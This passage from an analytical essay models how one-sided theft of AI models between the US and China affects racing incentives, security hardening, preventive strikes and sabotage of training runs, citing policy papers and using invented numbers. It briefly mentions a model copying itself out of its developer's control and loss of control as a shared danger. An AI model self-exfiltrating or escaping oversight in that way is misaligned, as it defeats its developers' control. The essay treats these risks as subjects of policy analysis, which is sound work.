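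*w*(1 − e^(−12/*w*))

where e is about 2.718. If the spies need 3 months on average, the expected lead is 2.9 months. If they need 24, it is 9.4 months, because there is a 61 percent chance that they don't succeed within the year.

Racing makes a country more likely to win and less likely to lose, so its stake is the lead it could win plus the rival lead it would avoid. If the stake is 24 months and racing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, racing is worth 4.8 months of lead. In the table, a country that steals quickly takes 3 months on average to do so. In the last row, China takes 3 months and the United States takes 24.

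| Who steals quickly | US lead | Chinese lead | Each country's stake | US stake if a rival's lead counts double | Chinese stake if a rival's lead counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals at all | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Both countries | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Only China | 2.9 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 21.8 | 15.3 |

Quick theft in both directions cuts the stake by three-quarters, but one-sided theft cuts it by only about half. A one-sided cap therefore still weakens the incentive to race, though much less than the cap-on-leads argument implies.

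If gains and losses count equally, the two countries have the same stake, because the lead one would win is the lead the other would suffer. But the United States would be racing mainly to avoid a Chinese lead and China mainly to win one, and each of these motives accounts for about three-quarters of that country's stake.

Governments may well fear a rival's lead more than they value their own. If each government counts its rival's lead double, the American stake is 21.8 months and the Chinese stake is 15.3, so the United States, which suffers the thefts, has the stronger reason to race. If each instead counted its own lead double, the two figures would be reversed.

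### What would change the numbers

The model makes several assumptions, and some earlier findings bear on them:

- **A lead lasts 12 months without theft.** Ordinary diffusion would probably let a follower catch up in six months to a little over a year. If it took nine months, the stake would be 18 months without theft, 10.4 with one-sided theft and 5.7 with quick theft both ways. If it took four months, the stakes would be 8, 5.9 and 4.4, and theft would make much less difference.
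- **A theft ends the lead completely.** China has fewer chips, so a stolen model might give it only part of what the United States gets from the same model. If each theft removed half the value of the remaining American lead, the stake with one-sided theft would rise from 12.4 to 16.9 months.
- **The thief can use the model immediately.** American officials might need four months to decide which company could have a stolen Chinese model. The expected Chinese lead would then be 10.8 months, and the stake 13.7.
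- **Either country can win.** If the lock-in claim were right and copying kept China behind, there would be no Chinese lead to win or avoid. Each country's stake would fall to 2.9 months.
- **Every month of lead is worth the same.** A decisive advantage might instead require six uninterrupted months. An American lead would survive that long only 14 percent of the time, and a Chinese lead 78 percent.
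- **Both governments know how quickly theft happens.** If Washington had not noticed the thefts, it would expect its own lead to last 12 months and would act on a stake of 21.4.
- **The risk of theft stays constant.** In reality, a spy inside a company may deliver one model after another within days, until someone catches him and the next theft takes years.

The lock-in claim would make the largest difference, but the evidence for its strong form is weak. The difference in chips is better established, and it makes the one-sided cap looser than it is in the basic model.

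### Why one eager country is enough

A country's stake matters only relative to the harm that racing causes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that gets there first receives a benefit *A*, and the other a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

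Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing, which corresponds to the stake in the earlier model. If the cost exceeds this product, the countries can also both stay at the normal pace, provided each trusts the other to do so.

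Abraham and her colleagues assume both countries have the same payoffs, which they list as a limitation. One-sided theft makes the payoffs unequal. Suppose a rival's lead counts double, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the shared danger is as bad as losing 3.5 months of lead. Accelerating is then worth 4.4 months of lead to the United States, which is more than the danger, so it accelerates whatever China does. It is worth only 3.1 months to China, which would rather stay at the normal pace if the United States did too.

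But China can't avoid the danger by holding back alone. Once the United States accelerates, both countries face it, and China can at least restore its even chance of winning by accelerating too. A one-sided cap therefore prevents a race only if it lowers both countries' stakes enough. With quick theft in both directions, accelerating would be worth 1.8 months to each country, and both could hold back.

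Abraham and colleagues also leave out the possibility that a second accelerating country would make a disaster more likely. If it did, this result would change, because China would have some reason to stay slow even while the United States accelerated.

### Letting the rival pay

A country that can steal may prefer to let its rival build the model. In the previous example, the drawback was a danger that both countries shared, but much of what a crash programme requires is money, chips and engineers, which only the country running it has to supply. If each country valued those resources as much as four months of lead, the programme would be worthwhile for the United States, where the benefit is 4.4 months, but not for China, where it is 3.1. One country would do the research and the other would copy it, as with the innovator and imitator in Amir and Wooders' model.

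Free-riding of this kind could calm the race, since China would spend less on winning if it relied on theft. But it couldn't rely on theft alone, because Chinese developers have to keep doing research to understand what spies bring them. Beijing would also be betting that its spies kept their access, which the United States could cut off just when the most important model was ready.

The American side might not relax either. Seeing capable Chinese developers but only a modest programme, it would have trouble telling whether China had chosen to follow or was hiding a larger effort.

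### A theft that starts a harder race

Even frequent theft may do little to slow the commercial race between AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three causes of racing among AI developers: their discounting of the future, the danger they impose on others, and the contest itself. Theft would mainly affect the contest and leave the other two in place.

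A theft could then make things worse. Suppose an American company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it at once. Alarmed, the US government secures the company so well that nobody can steal its later models. The United States has lost its lead, but its next lead would last the full 12 months. In the basic model, each country's stake rises from 12.4 months to 21.4. If the government had secured the company before the theft, the United States would have entered the same contest with a lead, and might have used it to negotiate or slow down.

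*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes a similar example from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, and the leak triggers a sprint to copy and scale up the system. A scenario can show that these events are coherent as a sequence, but not that they are likely.

Suppose an American company has a model that can do 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, it needs four months to build a much better model and another four to build a superintelligent one that could dominate any rival. Without theft, China would need at least 12 months to match the first model, and American planners think it might then need as little as five more to reach superintelligence. The Americans therefore have 17 months for eight months of work, and can devote more than half of their computing power to safety. If China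 steals the first model, the Americans have only five months for the same work, and can't be sure of winning even at full speed.

This calculation is very cautious. If China has a fifth of the chips and works at a fifth of the speed, as in the earlier example, the planners' central estimate for the two steps should be 40 months. The five months are the low end of their range for a single step, so ten months for the two steps would be more consistent. The Americans would then have 22 months without the theft and ten with it, and could just finish in time. The theft still shortens their time by 12 months on either calculation. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of chips, the central estimate for China falls from 40 months to about 18, and the planners' fear looks more reasonable.

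The scenario is a serious problem for the cap-on-leads argument because both sides know that models are stolen quickly, and they race anyway. The argument assumes that spies can also steal the winner's next model. If the model after that ends the contest, a country can't count on stealing it in time.

### Not knowing how far ahead the rival is

The opposite worry is that uncertainty about a rival can start the spiral of spending described earlier, which may be more dangerous than parity. Paid access to the rival's models doesn't remove that uncertainty, because a government can't easily check that the model it is using is the rival's best or that the rival hasn't deliberately weakened it. A stolen copy would be much better evidence of the rival's capabilities.

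Theft reassures each country about the present, but it also gives both a reason to hurry, because a stolen research model can be used to build the next one. A country that leaves the model idle may fall far behind a rival that uses it. Nuclear warheads differ in this respect, since a country with several thousand gains little from another thousand, however many its rival has.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that when countries learn about a rival's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide and harder if it is narrow. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead gives a large chance of victory. Quick theft should make a small lead less decisive because the lead would not last, but one-sided theft would have this effect only on American leads.

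One-sided theft would also let Chinese leaders know how good the best American model was, while American leaders would have to guess how good the best Chinese one was. The United States would have to spend more in case China was secretly ahead, and China would see that spending.

This could also undermine an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but both companies keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either outcome can last, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might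 also apply to the United States and China.

In part of that middle range, whether the companies can hold back depends on secrecy. Suppose companies hide new models for six months and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. A company that breaks the agreement can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead once the rival starts racing too. A longer delay increases the lead and therefore the incentive to cheat.

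Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies face the same delay in seeing each other's progress. If Chinese spies saw each American model as soon as it existed, but American agencies had to wait for Chinese models to be released, only China could gain a head start by cheating. The United States would then have good reason to reject an agreement, even if China intended to keep it. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay without passing on the weights.

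However, better visibility can make an early stop harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop for good but aren't sure their rival is rational enough to stop too. If trust is moderate, improving what each company can see may at first have this effect, because each becomes more willing to wait until the other has stopped. Once companies can detect a stop quickly enough, stopping becomes stable again. With one-sided theft, China would be better placed to wait, since it could confirm an American halt much sooner than the United States could confirm a Chinese one.

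### Whether a shorter lead makes the leader careful

Theft can shrink the prize for winning and also make the race closer, and a close race may be less safe. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of how capability, hostility and information affect the precautions that competing developers take. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises the model as showing that the risk is greatest when the competitors are hostile, know each other's progress and are almost level. Because espionage tends to create all three conditions, the essay concludes that it probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

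That conclusion is reasonable if the race is going to happen anyway. But Abraham and her colleagues point out that the 2016 model leaves out the incentives behind each competitor's decision to invest, and the cap-on-leads argument is about that decision. Quick theft might lead to fewer crash programmes but make the remaining ones more reckless.

A closer race can be more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a country would use a powerful technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Theft could then do harm by leading China to use a system it otherwise wouldn't have. If hostility is high, a country far behind may see recklessness as its only chance of winning, and theft could make it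 more careful by narrowing the gap.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this last possibility. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. They also tended to keep choosing it after both players had done so. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a one-sided cap could make China more careful by keeping it close to the United States. If China took the lead, the United States couldn't catch up by stealing, so it would be the more likely of the two to take risks.

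A danger that both countries take seriously could restrain them regardless of which one can steal from the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game and adding powerful new weapons make the rivalry worse, while adding shared risks that build up over time can make cooperation possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and examines when self-interest alone would lead two countries to stop. The answer depends partly on how much the winner gains over the loser, and theft reduces that gain.

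In the earlier example, a rival's lead counted double and accelerating raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Without theft, both countries could hold back if they thought the shared danger was worse than losing 7.2 months of lead. One-sided theft would lower that threshold to 4.4 months, and quick theft in both directions would lower it to 1.8 months.

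## How a one-sided limit changes the incentives to harden and to strike

If the United States loses most of its lead to theft, the obvious remedy is hardening, which means making weights and secrets more difficult to steal or copy. But China could then no longer count on soon having whatever American companies build, and a country that can no longer copy a dangerous project has more reason to attack it.

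### Who gains from hardening and who pays

The country that leaks more gains more from better security. In the earlier numerical model, Chinese spies took three months on average to steal an American AI model, and American spies took 24 months to steal a Chinese one. If better American security raised the three months to 24, the expected American lead would grow from 2.9 months to 9.4. If better Chinese security raised the 24 months to 48, the expected Chinese lead would grow only from 9.4 months to 10.6.

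But American companies have too little reason to provide that security, because of the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described. Suppose hardening costs a developer $500 million a year in slower research, lost recruits and lost sales, while theft would cost the developer only $200 million but cost the United States the equivalent of another $2 billion in military advantage. Hardening would then be worthwhile for the country but not for the company. The company would need a subsidy of at least $300 million, or a law that slowed its competitors equally.

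One company's security also brings little national benefit if its competitors remain easy to steal from. If four American developers have models within a month of each other and three of them harden, China can steal from the fourth and lose only about a month. Most of the national benefit comes when the last leading developer hardens.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that very strict security, such as intense surveillance and air-gapping (keeping computers off outside networks), could also discourage talented researchers from joining a project. Screening by nationality would be especially damaging because, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a large share of the top researchers in a secret American project would have to be Chinese nationals.

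### American measures in 2025 and 2026

American companies' security commitments vary widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Closing the gaps would take large investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings, though a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly.

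Some companies have also restricted who can use their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This stops copiers from buying the model's answers but does not protect the weights. It may make the weights a more attractive target, because a rival has no other way to get those capabilities.

In its most drastic step, in June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic, through the Commerce Department, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The stated concern was apparently that the models could help hackers. While the shutdown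 lasted, it would have stopped anyone from distilling the two models through paid access, but it did nothing to prevent espionage. It also showed how much a company can lose when the government bars foreigners from using its product.

In September, government agencies warned companies about Chinese distillation. In November, the Commerce Department formally abolished its unenforced licence requirement for exporting weights. Neither measure pays companies for stronger defences or sets a minimum level of security.

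European law comes closer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release and theft. A code of practice specifies measures such as encryption, safeguards against insiders and simulated attacks, and also covers the possibility that a model copies itself out of its developer's control. American developers that sell such models in Europe have to comply, so a careful company is less likely to lose ground to a careless competitor.

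### Whether closing one route moves effort to another

Spies who can no longer steal model weights may steal something else. Suppose China would catch up in 10 months on average through ordinary diffusion alone, 20 through distillation alone, and 12 through weight theft alone. In Commey's model, the expected lag with all three is 4.3 months, and ending weight theft would raise it to 6.7 months. But if the spies switched to algorithmic secrets, and that route alone would take 24 months, the lag would be only 5.2 months, which cancels about three-fifths of the benefit of ending weight theft.

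Anthropic says that Zhipu switched to copying other models after running into Fable's safeguards. *Against racing to AGI* notes that less ambitious operations than stealing weights, such as distillation, can still erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. But copiers can't always switch methods. A company that buys Claude's answers through resellers may not have anyone who can break into Anthropic, though it might ask a Chinese intelligence service for help.

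Protection against theft can also conflict with protection against attack. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security to concentrate a project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single strike. Spreading the project over many sites would make it harder to destroy but give spies more buildings, networks and employees to target.

### When a preventive strike is likely

The most direct study of AI and preventive attack is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND published a later version, from which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the main conditions. Attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Four things influence the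 decision:

1. how the balance of power will shift
2. how well the available ways of stopping the shift would work
3. what they would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands from a rival that has become stronger

Theft mainly affects the first of these, because a lead that spies can end within months is less frightening than one that lasts. But theft may not end every lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones. If an American model speeds up the research behind the next model, a thief with few chips could fall behind again soon after each theft.

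A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how theft could prevent a strike. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an American project will give the United States a decisive advantage, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. A limited strike has a 40 percent chance of stopping the project, so its benefit to China is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. If China counts retaliation and the risk of a wider war as a loss of 10, the strike is worthwhile. Now suppose Chinese spies have an 80 percent chance of stealing the model in time, and that a stolen copy removes the danger. The chance of an American decisive advantage falls to 10 percent and the benefit of a strike to 4, so China does better to wait.

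Real leaders would be much less certain of the costs, and Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also report, in the abstract of the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That is plausible, since a country that already has AGI knows what it is worth and may have better weapons, whereas the country behind would have to start a war based on a forecast. We therefore have to consider the leading country's temptation to strike as well as the follower's.

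### If the United States leads and leaks

This is roughly the present situation, if the openness view is right. China has insurance because it can expect to obtain an American model that threatens it. IAPS similarly argues that China may see no need to attack if it can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

The United States also has less reason to attack, because it has no secure monopoly to preserve. It might consider bombing Chinese data centres if it discovered a theft, but China could easily copy the stolen file and hide it elsewhere.

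China's chip shortage limits how well a stolen copy protects it against an American decisive advantage. If the copy removed only half of the danger in the calculation above, the chance of such an advantage would be 30 percent and the benefit of a strike would be 12, just enough to make it worthwhile. Whether the leak prevents a strike therefore depends partly on how much China can do with what it steals.

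The leak could also make sabotage easier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They rank actions against a rival's project from espionage up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, and they put the theft of weights at the same level as covert attacks that degrade training. An intruder who can read a developer's files may also be able to alter them, and the developer may not be able to tell which the intruder meant to do.

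But a country that steals models has good reason not to sabotage the project it is copying. A ruined model isn't worth stealing, and sabotage could expose the access needed for the next theft. An American lead that leaks to China is therefore safer for both countries than it first appears, as long as China thinks stealing models will be enough.

### If the United States leads and has just hardened

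China's position is much worse if the United States has shut out Chinese spies but is still ahead, and the calculated benefit of a strike rises from 4 back to 20. Katzke and Futerman call this a dilemma for a race to superintelligence. If espionage works, rivals can keep pace, and if it doesn't, the project may provoke military intervention. In their view, a country can run such a race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how far along the project is, or think they can win. The leak helps to meet the last condition by keeping China close behind.

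The most dangerous time may be just before the hardening is complete. Suppose Chinese intruders now have a 30 percent chance of ruining an American training run, but would have only a 5 percent chance after the hardening. If the United States would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, sabotage now would reduce that chance by 15 percentage points, while sabotage after the hardening would reduce it by only 2.5. If China expects to need sabotage eventually, it has a strong reason to act before the hardening is complete.

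It would more likely steal the newest model first. Theft is cheaper and less provocative, but it helps only briefly if American companies finish a better model every few months.

With a secure lead, the United States might also be tempted to damage Chinese projects before they caught up. It would have a monopoly worth preserving, a situation Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more dangerous. However, hardening alone would give it no new means of damaging those projects.

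However, hardening is unlikely to be quick. RAND estimates that the strongest defences could take years to develop, and spies can still recruit people after they lose access to a network. China would probably lose its access gradually and might not know when it had lost all of it. That would make a last-minute attack less likely, though it could leave China overconfident about what it could still steal.

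Physical fortification would be easier to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, leaving rivals plenty of time to sabotage it during construction. They compare fortification to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because a country that could block retaliation might dare to attack. They similarly want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres.

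Strong network security has a similar effect, because it blocks the spying and cyber sabotage that MAIM depends on. Yet MAIM's proponents also want better security to keep dangerous models from terrorists. To reconcile these aims, IAPS suggests that people who prefer deterrence by sabotage to an American race could ask companies not to pursue SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Rivals could then still see some of the project and disrupt it without missiles, while companies at SL4 would keep out criminals and most routine state operations. But China would need a top-priority operation to steal a model, so theft would be slower and less certain insurance.

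### If China leads and the United States cannot steal

An American government in this position would lack insurance and know little about the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that Chinese developers are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. It adds that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a breakthrough may come from a better method. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 surprised them in January 2025, even though DeepSeek worked partly in public.

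With poor information, American intelligence might miss a Chinese breakthrough, or mistake a chip purchase for an ordinary cloud service for a superintelligence project. False alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China is close to a decisive advantage, and that American agencies would notice a real danger 80 percent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there was none. About 30 percent of their alarms would be true. If a stolen copy of the best Chinese model raised the detection rate to 95 percent and cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, about 83 percent would be true.

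Better information does not always calm a government, though. If a stolen model proved that China was about to win, the United States would have more reason to strike.

Officials under pressure might not wait for better evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which people played American officials responding to AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Role-playing exercises are weak evidence about a real crisis, but this result fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about lasting advantages matter.

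The United States might also become a target. If China had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly, American data centres would be the obvious ones to disable, because the United States has the chips to catch up. But those chips would also be insurance against falling behind. American companies could run far more copies of a slightly worse model, and could train a successor faster once they discovered how China had built its AGI.

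This case also assumes that American agencies cannot infiltrate Chinese developers, which nobody has shown. The NSA's operation against Huawei suggests they might be able to.

### If neither country can steal from the other

When both countries have sealed their projects, the one that is behind can't rely on leaks as insurance, and each may wrongly think it is behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that states have an incentive to strike first when progress is hidden and an advantage may be irreversible. It adds that the hacking and controls each side uses against the other make AI systems more fragile, and that mistrust prevents verification.

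In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how long such a period should last. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Two sealed projects racing at full speed would lack both the openness Kreps wants and the caution Brundage wants.

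Good security on both sides removes some easy ways to attack. If neither country can get into the other's networks, neither can secretly corrupt the other's training runs. Governments could still attack power stations and supply chains or launch missiles, but those attacks are harder to carry out in secret and more likely to provoke retaliation. There might be fewer attacks than if security were poor, but the ones that happened would probably be more serious.

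### Whether threats of attack would work

These cases are less alarming if AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or provide a perfect defence. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads, while an attacker could not test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

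If Fearon is right, losing the race is much less harmful than the racing argument assumes. In the calculation above, cutting the loss from 100 to 20 reduces the benefit of a strike from 20 to 4, so a strike isn't worthwhile even without theft. All four cases would then be safer, and who can steal from whom would matter less.

Katzke and Futerman assume the opposite for the sake of argument. They think superintelligence can give a decisive military advantage only if it undermines nuclear deterrence, so anyone who wants to race for that advantage must believe it will undermine deterrence. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be false. A Chinese government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack to save it.

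Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, doubts that either country could make a threat of sabotage credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious stage of development at which to attack. Two countries that relied on MAIM might therefore watch each other with growing paranoia and act on a mistake. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would allow one country to dominate. If so, ordinary diffusion would have more time to work, and theft would matter less as insurance.

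Mazarr's criticism is stronger against missile strikes than against cyber sabotage. A few well-placed intruders could damage a training run without destroying hundreds of buildings, and the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* puts such methods well below missiles. But those are the methods that hardening is most likely to defeat.

IAPS also roughly estimated how likely MAIM is to matter. It put a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance on China then taking action that delays American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance on the United States backing down. The product is about 25 percent. If easy theft halved the chance that China would act, it would fall to about 13 percent. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they show that theft could matter even if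 the other steps stayed the same.

Other RAND researchers would rely on resilience rather than theft or threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. For example, the country could spread its computing over more sites and keep critical services working after a cyberattack. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience.

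Resilience is especially valuable to a country that cannot steal its rival's secrets, because it can build resilience without those secrets or the rival's consent. If the United States could survive a period in which China led in AI, it would have less reason to strike during that period. But nobody can be sure which defences would work against a much more capable AI, and measures that protect one country's data centres may make its rival more anxious about that country securing a lead.

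### Substitutes for theft

A country with a stolen model knows what its rival has and can use it too. A substitute would need to provide at least one of these benefits.

Inspection mainly provides information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project follows agreed limits, without revealing trade secrets. Such AI inspectors don't yet exist, and human inspectors might learn too much. This is a common problem in arms control, where inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying but not so much that they threaten its security. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is particularly difficult to inspect because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a narrow ban on superintelligence projects, because these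 would need very large data centres and would be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspection need not be perfect. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If a one-sided cap allows a Chinese lead to last, the United States' payoff from being left behind may be far below 0. If it were −9, the United States should hold back only if it saw more than a 56 percent chance that China would too.

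Beijing also has little reason to accept inspections while it can learn more by spying, much as Moscow had little reason to accept Open Skies. American hardening might therefore make an inspection agreement more attractive to China, if the two countries got through the hardening without a crisis.

Shared access would provide some capability as well. Mueller lists technology-sharing as one way to make a rival prefer peace to attack. The United States could let Chinese organisations use an advanced model on American servers, for instance to find weaknesses in their own software. But the June 2026 directive showed that users can lose such access suddenly. China could rely on the model in a crisis only if it held the weights, and the United States would give up much of its lead by handing them over.

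Promises could reduce the danger without either country sharing anything. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. IAPS considers a promise by the United States not to use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, which it might back by training its models to refuse to help. China would have good reason to doubt that promise, because a stronger United States could later retrain the models.

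Giving notice before hardening is the easiest option, but it has the most obvious flaw. It would keep China from mistaking a sudden loss of access for preparation for an attack, but it would also give Chinese spies a deadline for stealing or sabotaging what they could. American companies could instead quietly close the most damaging routes before announcing the hardening. If the US government wanted China to give up theft without fearing an American lead it could neither observe nor copy, it would have to offer inspections or shared access before the remaining routes closed, and Beijing would have to believe the offer would last.
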